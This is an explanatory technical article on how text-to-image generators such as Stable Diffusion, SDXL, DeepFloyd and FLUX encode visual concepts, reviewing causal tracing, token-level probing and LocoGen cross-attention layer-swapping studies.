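# Where visual concepts are stored in the weights of image-generation networks

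## The parts of an image generator and what it means for a concept to be stored

A text-to-image generator is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Infinity are well-known examples. Its makers train it on millions or billions of captioned images, using an algorithm that adjusts a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the networks perform well. After training, the weights stay fixed and are saved in a file called a checkpoint. A concept is anything that a prompt can name and a picture can show, such as a cat, the Eiffel Tower or the style of Van Gogh. No entry in the checkpoint is labeled "cat", so researchers have to find out by experiment which weights a concept depends on.

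People who ask where a concept is stored are often asking one of two questions without saying which. They may want to know where the concept enters the computation, the point where the words "Van Gogh" begin to influence the picture. Or they may want to know which weights hold what the concept looks like, such as the thick strokes, the swirling sky and the particular yellows. The answers can differ, because a layer could pass the name along without storing anything about the strokes. Following a single prompt through a single model helps separate the two questions.

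### One prompt, from text to picture

A user might give the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh" to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway released in October 2022. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a latent diffusion model with three parts: a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design.

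The text encoder runs first. A small program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the encoder turns them into a table of numbers that always has 77 rows and 768 columns. *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025) explains that the model also needs a second table of the same size, computed from an empty text, for reference. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes it as fixed and pretrained, which means it did not change while the rest of the model learned to generate images. Anything the encoder stores about Van Gogh therefore comes from its training on matching images with captions.

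Next comes the denoiser, in this model a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. It starts from pure random noise, in a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each. This grid is the latent, a compressed stand-in for the picture. At every step the U-Net estimates how much of the latent is noise, a sampling rule removes part of it, and the U-Net runs again on the result, typically for some dozens of steps. Each step in fact takes two estimates, one with the prompt's table and one with the empty text's. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, write the combination as

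$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t, c is the encoded prompt and α is a number the user chooses. The difference in the brackets is what the prompt changed, and the formula exaggerates it. Engineers call this classifier-free guidance.

Finally, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the clean latent into a 512 by 512 picture in one pass. The picture has 786,432 colour values, 48 times as many as the 16,384 numbers in the latent. Rombach and colleagues designed the autoencoder to handle fine detail that the eye hardly notices, so that the denoiser could learn the "semantic and conceptual composition of the data". Researchers looking for concepts therefore concentrate on the denoiser and the text encoder. Some generators have no compression stage. *PixelDiT* (2025),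 for example, presents a text-to-image model that removes noise from the pixels directly.

### What training leaves in the weights

A training step for the denoiser goes like this. The program takes a captioned image and encodes it to a latent z_0. It draws a random step t and a random noise pattern ε, and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here α_t (unrelated to the guidance strength above) falls as t grows, so that late steps are nearly all noise. The U-Net receives z_t, t and the encoded caption τ(y), and has to say what ε was. The loss is the squared error of its answer, averaged over images, noise patterns and steps:

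$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\big\|^2$$

The training algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this number. If the image is a Van Gogh landscape, a network that has learned how the strokes tend to run can separate paint from noise better than one that has not, so the adjustments favour weights that encode some regularity in the strokes. The procedure does not specify which weights should encode it.

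Many newer models use a variant called rectified flow. *Seg4Diff* (2025) describes it as drawing a straight line between image and noise and having the network learn the velocity along that line. The consequence for storage is the same.

The checkpoint contains no image files. As Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026) point out in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, a trained network has no access to its training images when it generates, so it relies on what it learned. It differs in this from the idealised denoiser described by some theories of diffusion, which compares its noisy input with patches of the training images and copies from the best matches. A trained network may still produce near-copies, since the model card reports some memorisation of images that appeared more than once in the training data. A later section covers this.

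The parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 differ a good deal in size.

| Part | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | estimates the noise in the latent | 859.5 million |
| Text encoder | turns the prompt into a 77 × 768 table | 123.1 million |
| Autoencoder | converts pictures to latents and back | about 84 million |

*LightFair* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in image generators, gives the exact parameter counts for the U-Net and the text encoder. The autoencoder's count comes from *Align your Latents* (2023), which builds a video generator on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a version with the same architecture. About 50 million of the autoencoder's 84 million parameters are in the decoder, according to *SnapFusion* (2023). The three parts total a little under 1.07 billion parameters, four fifths of them in the U-Net.

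### Weights, activations and layers

Most parameters are in weight matrices. A weight matrix is a rectangular table of learned numbers that the network multiplies by a vector to get another vector. The vectors are activations, numbers that the network computes anew for each input. The 77 by 768 table for the Van Gogh prompt consists of activations. A prompt about a cat produces a different table from the same 123 million weights.

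Cross-attention is the layer through which the picture reads the prompt. Let φ(z) stand for the image's activations at some depth of the U-Net, one vector for each position in the grid. Rombach and colleagues define

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Every image position produces a query, and every token of the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of each query with every key and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key. For each position, a softmax turns the results into positive shares that add up to one. The layer multiplies each token's value by its share and adds up the results. If a position in the sky gives the token "Gogh" a share of 0.4, that token's value is multiplied by 0.4. An output matrix,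 W_O, then transforms the sum before the layer adds it to the image's activations. W_Q and W_K therefore determine how much each token contributes to a position, and W_V and W_O determine the content of that contribution. Each layer has several heads, which carry out this process in parallel with their own smaller matrices.

Self-attention uses the same formula as cross-attention, except that the keys and values, like the queries, come from the image. The network can use it to match the strokes in a patch of sky to those in another patch, without relying on any word in the prompt.

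The key and value matrices in cross-attention are small. A copy of the U-Net, ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-unet*, lists widths of 320, 640 and 1,280 for the image activations and 768 for the text, so a key matrix at the narrowest level has 320 × 768 = 245,760 entries. Across the U-Net's sixteen cross-attention layers, the key and value matrices total about 19 million parameters, a little over 2% of the network. The prompt affects the image only through these matrices. The remaining weights operate only on image activations, which carry traces of the text after cross-attention.

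Most of the others belong to residual blocks, self-attention and MLPs. A residual block computes a function f of its input x and outputs x + f(x). In a U-Net, f consists mainly of convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours. Because each block adds to its input instead of replacing it, a signal that one layer adds can remain in the sum for many layers. An MLP handles each position separately. One matrix widens the vector, a simple non-linear function suppresses some entries, and another matrix narrows the vector again. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) describes Z-Image, a 6.15-billion-parameter model in which the vector grows from 3,840 numbers to 10,240. Some researchers interpret these wide layers as memories, with one matrix recognising patterns and the other supplying content.

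### Where text meets image in different designs

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the table of vectors that encodes the prompt stays the same at every layer and denoising step. The image network uses it in sixteen cross-attention layers, so the places where the prompt enters are easy to list, though later designs have moved them.

The diffusion transformer, or DiT, replaces the U-Net with a stack of identical transformer blocks that treat the image as a sequence of patches. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced it and compared several ways to feed in a condition. Cross-attention required roughly 15% more computation and performed worse than adaLN-Zero, in which the condition sets scaling factors and shifts in every block. A concept supplied through adaLN-Zero has no attention map to inspect. PixArt-α returned to cross-attention to handle whole sentences. *DiT-Air* (2025)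 describes its blocks as self-attention among the image patches followed by cross-attention to fixed text vectors. As in a U-Net, the points where text enters can be counted, and there is one in each block.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a different architecture, the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), which *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) scaled to 8 billion parameters. It has no separate cross-attention. Text and image tokens form one sequence, and each token can attend to all the others. The attention table therefore has four parts: text to text, text to image, image to image and image to text. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) treats the part in which image tokens attend to text tokens as equivalent to cross-attention in U-Net models. The equivalence is limited because the text tokens also attend to the image and to each other,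 so the vectors for "Van Gogh" change from block to block. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) identifies this as the difference from U-Net models. If a researcher removes the style's name at block 20, other tokens may already have absorbed information from it.

Image generators can process text and images with separate weights or shared ones. *SeFi-Image* (2026) follows the layout of FLUX.2, in which the early blocks are double-stream, with separate matrices for text and image, and the later blocks are single-stream, with one set of matrices for both. Z-Image and MOSS-Image are single-stream throughout. In those models the same weight matrix processes the word "house" and a patch of the drawn house, so dividing the network into text weights and image weights no longer makes sense.

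The text encoders have also grown. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder was a seventh of the denoiser's size. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives 5 billion parameters for the generator, excluding the frozen text encoder, a language model almost twice as large at 9 billion. A published parameter count may thus leave out most of the weights used to generate an image from a prompt.

Autoregressive models predict the image piece by piece, each piece from those before it, instead of removing noise. In next-scale models, each piece is a whole picture at a higher resolution than the last. Infinity-2B, one of the models examined in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), goes through 13 scales, starting with a single 1 × 1 token for the entire canvas. Infinity receives the prompt through cross-attention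 in its blocks and also uses the text to build the input for that first token. The prompt thus influences the picture's coarsest layout before the model has generated anything, and every later scale can use the result.

### Four things "stored here" can mean

A claim that some layer stores Van Gogh's style can rest on any of four tests.

- The concept can be read out here. A researcher records the layer's activations and predicts from them whether the picture will show the style, or plots how strongly each image position attends to the word "Gogh".
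- Restoring this part brings the concept back. The researcher scrambles the name in the prompt, so that the style disappears, then copies in this one layer's activations from an undisturbed run and checks whether the style returns.
- Withholding the prompt here removes the concept. This layer gets a prompt without Van Gogh, while all the other layers get the full one.
- Changing these weights changes the concept. The researcher rewrites or retrains some parameters and looks at what the model now draws for the same prompt.

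Only one of the tests acts on the weights themselves, by changing them. Reading and restoring involve activations, and withholding involves an input, so the tests can give conflicting answers.

Reading out is the weakest evidence of the four. Because layers add to a running sum, a style signal may be readable at a depth where nothing uses it. Attention maps are misleading in a similar way. Li and colleagues found that attention in FLUX.1 concentrates in places such as the bottom-left corner of the image, whatever the picture shows, and that disturbing some of these heavily attended positions had little effect on the diffusion models' scores.

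Restoring and withholding can give opposite results because of how layers combine to produce a style. If any one of three layers can supply the style alone, restoring one brings it back, but withholding the name from one changes nothing because the other two still supply it. If the style needs all three layers together, restoring one isn't enough to bring it back, but withholding the name from one removes it.

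Restoration and editing experiments seem to conflict over the role of the cross-attention layers. Basu and colleagues restored the layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net one at a time and concluded that the cross-attention layers were not causally important for most of the attributes they tested. Yet they also cite work that alters or erases concepts by rewriting weights in those layers. Both results can be right, because an edit can change all sixteen cross-attention layers together. When only one is restored, the other fifteen still receive the scrambled prompt and may outweigh its effect.

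In the text encoder, it was enough to restore only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the concept's name. But the encoder outputs a table of 59,136 numbers, not an image, and restoring its activation works because an intact U-Net downstream can turn those numbers into a picture. The experiment identifies a point that the name must pass through, but even a clean restoration like this gives little evidence about which weights contain the brushstrokes.

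Changing weights can also mislead, even though it seems like the most direct test of where a concept is stored. Altering the autoencoder's last layer to swap yellow and blue would change every Van Gogh sky the model draws, but that wouldn't show that Van Gogh's style is stored there. The test is informative only when the edit changes one concept and leaves others alone. Even then, the edit may have cut the link from the name to the style while leaving the style itself intact in other weights.

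### The CLIP score as a judge

Three of these tests require deciding whether the style is present in the picture. For thousands of pictures, researchers usually use the CLIP score. The image half of CLIP turns the picture into a vector, the text half does the same for a description, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Basu and colleagues use this score to decide which layers count as causal, so their map of the network depends on it.

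The scores fall in a narrow range. *Align your Latents* reports the average score over video frames for six systems on the same set of descriptions. The lowest was 0.2402, for GODIVA, and the highest was 0.3049, for Make-A-Video, a small gap given how much their pictures differ. Some papers multiply the cosine by 2.5 or by 100, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

The CLIP score is a poor measure of style because one number covers the whole description. A plain photograph of a house already matches much of "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and adding a few generic swirls may make up most of the difference, so the score cannot distinguish a convincing imitation from a cliché. Identity is even harder to measure. CLIP was trained on captions, which name celebrities but seldom specify which woman or which tabby cat is in the picture, so a wrong face of the right general type can score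 well. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score is also not independent of the model, which uses CLIP's text encoder. A distinction that CLIP misses is likely to be missing from both the prompt's table and the score.

Comparing generated images with reference images avoids part of this problem. Kang and colleagues, for instance, used DINO, an image network trained without captions, to measure how far generated faces were from the outputs of two reference models. This method requires reference images of the concept, and it still reduces a likeness to one distance.

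## Causal tracing in the text encoder and the U-Net

Causal tracing repeats the restoring test on each component of a network in turn to find those whose clean activations bring a concept back. The method came from research on language models, and Basu and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion in 2023. They produced a detailed map in which style, objects, colour and action depended on different layers. The method worked much less well on some later generators.

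### Tracing a fact through a language model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model keeps its facts. When GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, receives the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", it predicts "Seattle". The researchers ran the model three times on each such sentence. In the clean run they recorded every activation. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", the vectors with which those tokens enter the network, and the model usually lost the answer. In the third run they added noise again but overwrote one activation, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The indirect effect of an activation h is the probability that this brings back:

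$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Here o is the correct answer, P_*[o] is its probability in the corrupted run, and the first term is its probability once h has its clean value again.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Meng and colleagues then restored only what the MLP or the attention layer had contributed at that token. The MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention contributions 1.6. When they restored an activation in a lower layer but held the MLPs at their corrupted values, the restoration lost its effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact while the model processes the end of the name. *Circuit-Diff*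 (2026) reproduces the experiment on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of disabling the MLPs and disabling attention differed most in layers 3 to 10.

All of this concerns activations. Meng and colleagues treated storage in the weights as a separate hypothesis and tested it by rewriting MLP weights.

### The same runs in an image generator

An image generator has no single correct answer whose probability researchers can measure, and its denoiser runs dozens of times for each picture, so Basu and colleagues adapted the three runs. For the caption "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the clean run generates the picture as usual. The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise only to the word embedding of "Van Gogh". The restored run has the same noise, but one layer receives its activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

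They did this for each of the U-Net's 70 layers: 16 self-attention layers, 16 cross-attention layers, 16 MLPs and 22 residual blocks. In the text encoder, they restored 12 self-attention layers and 12 MLPs, one token at a time. Their appendix lists the model as Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their later paper describes the same work as a study of version 1.5, which has the same architecture.

The CLIP score takes the place of the probability:

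$$\text{AIE} = \big|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corr}}, c)\,\big|$$

AIE is the average indirect effect, c is the original caption, and the two x's are the final images from the restored and corrupted runs. For a given caption, the corrupted image is the same whichever layer the researchers restore, so they dropped the second term and used only the restored image's score. This is enough to rank layers, but when the noise does little damage to an image, every layer scores well on it.

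Basu and colleagues used human judgements to set the CLIP score threshold for calling a layer causal. They took ten captions for each attribute, and people marked whether the image from each restored layer was faithful to its caption. The researchers kept the layers that passed on all ten captions, averaged each layer's CLIP score over the ten, and used the lowest average as the threshold. On the full set of hundreds of captions, they counted any layer that reached the threshold as causal. Because the CLIP score is weak at measuring style, some layers near the threshold may restore only the general look of a painting.

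### Causal layers in the U-Net

The captions mainly covered four attributes. The researchers also wrote captions about viewpoint and number but mostly set them aside, because the undamaged model often got those attributes wrong, so there was no reliable output to restore.

| Attribute | Captions | Example | A layer that restored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 560 | airplane in the style of Van Gogh | first self-attention layer |
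| Objects | 168 | a photo of a vase in a room | a residual block in the second stage |
| Colour | 560 | a black vase | an MLP in the second stage |
| Action | 56 | a giraffe eating | cross-attention in the middle block |

These are examples, and each attribute had several causal layers, spread throughout the U-Net but more densely in the half that enlarges the image than in the half that shrinks it. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colour or action. Cross-attention in the middle block was causal only for action. Basu and colleagues concluded that the U-Net distributes its knowledge over many components, whereas Meng and colleagues had found facts concentrated in a few neighbouring layers of GPT.

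The style result looks odd given the layer's position. In each pass through the U-Net, the first self-attention layer runs before the first cross-attention layer, so it has not yet received anything from the prompt in that pass. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same random noise, the layer's activations are identical in both at the first denoising step. They can differ later only because the latents differ, since earlier steps of the clean run have begun to produce a Van Gogh. Copying the layer's clean activations into the corrupted run therefore amounts to giving it information from that partly finished image at each later step. The test does not identify which layers produced the image's style.

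A supplementary experiment supports the same conclusion. Basu and colleagues replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the layer they restored. In the examples they show, restoring the second-stage residual block still brought the object back. The activations at that depth evidently contain enough information about a vase for the rest of the U-Net to finish drawing it without any prompt. But that information could have come from any of the several cross-attention layers that run before the block, or from earlier denoising steps, whose results the latent carries.

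### A single state in the text encoder

The result for the text encoder was much simpler. The only causal state for all four attributes was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, which is "Gogh" in the Van Gogh caption. Restoring other self-attention layers at that token, such as the fifth or sixth, did not bring the concept back. Basu and colleagues found the same causal state in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder with 46 layers.

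CLIP's attention runs in one direction, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The encoder therefore can't combine the two halves of the name until the "Gogh" token, and the first self-attention layer is the earliest layer where it can do so. *TIE* (2026), a method for making images follow their prompts more closely, uses attention in this layer to measure how strongly an attribute is bound to its object. Both facts make it more plausible that the layer is important for assembling names and phrases.

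Its early position may matter as much as its function. After the last word of the prompt, Stable Diffusion fills the remaining rows of its 77-row table with copies of an end-of-text token. Because these copies come last, they can contain information from the entire prompt. According to *STEDiff* (2026), a single end token is enough to generate a picture similar to the one the full prompt produces. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that the end token determines the overall content of the image, especially its shapes, while the word tokens still convey some attributes, such as a brown colour.

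If the U-Net takes much of its information from the end tokens, a clean activation at "Gogh" helps most when later layers of the encoder can still pass it on to those tokens. Eleven blocks remain after a restoration in the first layer, but few or none remain after one near the output. This may partly explain why only the first layer qualified, even if that layer stores nothing about particular painters.

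### SDXL and DeepFloyd

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer generators, including SDXL and DeepFloyd. SDXL is a larger successor to Stable Diffusion that uses two CLIP-type encoders in parallel. DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model trained only on text.

| Model | Text encoder | Single causal state in the encoder | Causal layers in the U-Net |
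|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | yes | many |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP ViT-H | yes | many |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-G | no | about 5% |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | no | no strong ones |

The single causal state appeared only in models with one CLIP text encoder. It did not appear in SDXL, probably because SDXL's U-Net receives the output of two encoders, and restoring a clean activation in one leaves the other's output corrupted.

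DeepFloyd can draw a dog in a forest, so its weights must contain what it needs to do so. The negative result from causal tracing in its U-Net shows only that restoring one layer was not enough, as one would expect if a concept needs several layers. The same paper did find layers that control concepts in both SDXL and DeepFloyd by withholding the prompt instead, using LocoGen, which the next section describes. *DifFRACT* (2026) approaches the problem differently, by tracing pathways through many components of a diffusion transformer at once.

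### Which token carries the concept

T5 is particularly difficult to trace because each token can attend to every other, including later ones, so the last token of a name has no special position. Basu and colleagues tried to edit DeepFloyd by remapping the vector of the last subject token, an approach that had worked with CLIP. The edits failed, and they attributed this to essential information in tokens beyond the last subject token.

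In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single token's vector is enough to produce the whole item that the token belongs to. They encoded a full prompt, kept one token's vector, replaced all the others with the vectors of empty padding, and generated a picture. A vision-language model then judged whether the picture showed the whole item. They ran the test on 1,053 prompts, mostly with FLUX-schnell, whose main encoder is T5.

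T5 concentrated information more than its architecture would suggest. In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough on its own to produce the item, and usually only one or two tokens were. The position of these tokens was hard to predict. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was sufficient. A method that always restores or edits the last token would miss both. In Gemma, a language model that the image generator SANA uses as its encoder, attention runs in one direction and the informative token was consistently the last. CLIP put most of the meaning into one summary token.

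Information seldom passed from one item to another. The vectors of one item produced a picture containing the other in only about 11% of 15,950 pairs. Last-token edits on T5 may therefore fail less because concepts spread across the whole prompt than because they end up at unpredictable positions within a name, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test DeepFloyd itself.

When information did pass between items in a prompt, it could change which concept the model drew. Given "bats fly around a baseball stadium", a generator may draw baseball bats. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 such prompts that produced pictures of the wrong meaning. In 93% of cases, the error was already present in the ambiguous word's encoded vectors. Encoding "bats fly" separately and inserting the resulting vectors into the full prompt's table of vectors reduced the share of wrong meanings in FLUX-schnell from 94%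 to 14%.

This experiment separates selecting a concept from storing its appearance. The denoiser's weights did not change in the swap and could produce both the wooden bat and the animal, while the encoder determined which appeared. T5 was trained without pictures, so it could not have learned from them what either one looks like. It can pass on facts from text, such as that bats have wings, but the parts of the generator trained on images must supply how a wing looks in pixels. The argument is weaker for CLIP, whose text encoder was trained alongside an image network.

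### How much the denoiser needs from its encoder

A text encoder represents each word in a prompt and adjusts that representation to the rest of the prompt. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, removed the adjustment by averaging each word's encoded vectors over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. If a prompt has "red" in second position and later mentions a cube, the average for "red" retains the word and its position but no information about the cube.

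Three diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, worked well with these simplified tables. A vision-language model compared the pictures with those from the normal tables and rated them at least as good in 65% or more of cases for most combinations of model and benchmark. It rated the normal pictures at least as good as the simplified ones in 70% to 90% of cases. When pictures had to contain written text, the simplified versions were rated at least as good in only 24% to 37% of cases. The older U-Nets failed almost completely, with simplified versions rated at least as good in 4% of cases for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

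These models differ in their encoders and training as well as their denoisers. Spingarn and colleagues therefore also compared a transformer and a U-Net with the same frozen T5 encoder on a synthetic benchmark. The rates were 68% for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net. This result limits how far the findings from tracing Stable Diffusion's encoder apply to current models. In the older generators, the encoder had to combine words into phrases before the U-Net could use them. Diffusion transformers can do much of this themselves, so the transformer, rather than the encoder, may now combine "Van" and "Gogh" into the name of a painter.

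### Language models as encoders

Many recent generators use a general-purpose language model or vision-language model as the encoder. According to *Semantic Routing* (2026), designers usually pass a single layer of it to the denoiser, mostly the second to last. FLUX.2 joins the activations of layers 10, 20 and 30. *GRAN-TED* (2025) cites evidence that normalising and averaging all the layers gives better results than taking one. Newer types of encoder are not necessarily better. In a comparison for the open model *i1* (2026), T5Gemma models, which have a separate encoder and decoder like T5, did better than representative language models of the ordinary text-generating kind.

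The choice matters because information present in the middle of a language model can be hard to recover from its last layer. In *Analysis-by-Proxy*, Baron, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-Image-Edit, which edits pictures from written instructions. Its encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, takes in both the picture and the instruction, but the denoiser receives only the output of the last of the encoder's 28 layers. The researchers used 200 crowded scenes, with instructions such as recolouring the third scooter from the left. When they asked the encoder model in words to locate the target, it gave a correct box 89.0% of the time. The full system edited the right object and nothing else in 57.5% of cases.

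To look for the missing information, Baron and colleagues trained small networks to predict the target's box from the encoder's activations. Networks that used middle layers learned faster and predicted better than those that used the last layer. The most informative layer varied with the prompt. Within that layer, the signal was concentrated in a few tokens, typically the nouns and adjectives that identified the target. Edits became more accurate when the researchers drew the predicted box onto the input picture and fine-tuned the denoiser to use it.

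This evidence comes mainly from reading out information, which does not establish that the denoiser uses it. It also concerns an object's location in a given picture, and appearance could behave differently. Still, it is a reason not to expect one fixed causal state in these encoders. If the best layer changes from prompt to prompt, averaging over hundreds of captions, as in the Stable Diffusion experiments, could hide a strong effect for each caption.

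### From a restored activation to the weights

Causal tracing tests whether an activation is sufficient. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with the reverse experiment, which damages one component in an otherwise clean run to test whether that component is necessary. Neither experiment shows where the information in an activation came from, because an activation depends on all the computation before it. Style in Stable Diffusion's first self-attention layer is an extreme case, because the relevant computation took place in earlier denoising steps.

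For language models, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing identifies the weights to change. The researchers took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, measured each layer's tracing effect for each fact, and then tried to overwrite the fact by editing an MLP at various layers. If tracing located the stored fact, edits should have worked best where the effect was largest. But the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative.

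Average edit success scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last. For many facts, tracing effects were strongest well outside the layers that researchers normally edit, yet editing the usual layers still changed those facts. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override what several others contribute, because each layer adds to a running sum. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, which is a different question from which weights to edit. Their data are short factual sentences in English, and a visual style might behave differently, but image generators also add each layer's output to a running sum.

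Tracing and editing agreed better in CLIP's text encoder. Basu and colleagues used their tracing result to build an editing method, DiffQuickFix, which removed concepts when they applied it to the first self-attention layer but not to any of the other eleven. The edit leaves the U-Net unchanged, however, and they warn that a carefully optimised prompt could still make the edited model produce the concept.

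## Cross-attention layers that control a concept in U-Nets

LocoGen withholds a concept's name from a few layers of an otherwise normal run, whereas causal tracing repairs one layer in a damaged run. Basu and colleagues introduced LocoGen, which covers only cross-attention layers, in the 2024 paper that reported the weak results of causal tracing on SDXL and DeepFloyd. In most of the models they tested, two to five neighbouring layers were enough to control a style, an object or the identity of an office-holder.

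### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

Normally, all sixteen cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 receive the same table of vectors for the prompt. To find the layers that control Van Gogh's style, the researchers choose a window of m neighbouring layers and, at every denoising step, give them the table for "a house in the style of a painting". The other layers get the table for "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the picture shows a house but not Van Gogh's style, the layers in the window control that style. The researchers then move the window by one layer and repeat the test.

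The CLIP score decides which window did best. For style and objects, the chosen window starts at the layer

$$j^* = \arg\min_j \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}(T_i,\, x_{i,j})$$

where T_i is the i-th of N original prompts and x_{i,j} is the picture generated from it with layers j to j + m − 1 swapped. A low score means that the picture no longer matches the prompt that names the artist. For facts, the swapped-in prompt contains a new answer, such as "Joe Biden" in place of "President of the United States", and the best window is the one whose pictures match that answer most closely.

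The method searches for the smallest number of layers, m, at which some window passes a threshold score. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, widening the window from layer 8 stopped improving the style score after two layers, so m was set to 2.

### What a search of adjacent layers can miss

The layers that control a concept need not, in principle, be adjacent. Searching only adjacent layers saves computation, because each candidate group requires generating a new set of images. Sixteen layers contain 120 pairs, of which only 15 are adjacent. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which allow about 12 million groups of five but only 66 groups of five adjacent layers.

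However, LocoGen can't isolate layers that lie far apart, and some attributes seem to depend on such layers. In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) had already given different prompts to different layers of Stable Diffusion. They divided the U-Net into coarse layers, which work on small grids of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 positions, and fine layers, which work on larger grids. With "green lizard" in the coarse layers and "red cube" in the fine ones, the model drew a red lizard. Swapping the prompts gave a green cube. Because a U-Net shrinks the image and then enlarges it, four of the fine layers come before the coarse ones and six come after, so a window of adjacent layers can't include all the fine layers without also including all the coarse ones.

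In a larger experiment, Voynov and colleagues used 64 pairs of prompts such as "blue car, impressionism" and "red house, graffiti". They gave the second prompt to the middle layer and then to more and more layers on either side. The object changed once the coarse layers had the second prompt, but the colour changed fully only when every layer had it. Style fell between the two, and all layers contributed to it somewhat.

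The apparent conflict with a two-layer window for style may arise because Voynov and colleagues were replacing one style with another, whereas LocoGen only had to make a style less recognisable. A style could draw on every layer and still lose much of its character when two important layers stop receiving the artist's name.

### Locations in five models

The table gives the first layer of each window that Basu and colleagues identified. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

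| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts | Window size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 5 (3 for style) |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | varies | varies | varies | 3 |

The window sizes are less certain than the starting points because the paper gives inconsistent values. For style in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the main text gives two layers, but a caption and the appendix give three. For facts in SDXL, the main text gives three and a caption gives five. The appendix lists a single value of five for SDXL, though the main text and the caption both give three for style. According to the appendix, the researchers tuned the window on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then searched the other models only around a similar share of their layers.

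In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the window for objects includes the 8 by 8 layer in the middle of the U-Net, which agrees with the finding that coarse layers determine the object. The style window comes just after it, at a resolution of 16 by 16. This is more surprising, since the fine layers had the most influence on colour.

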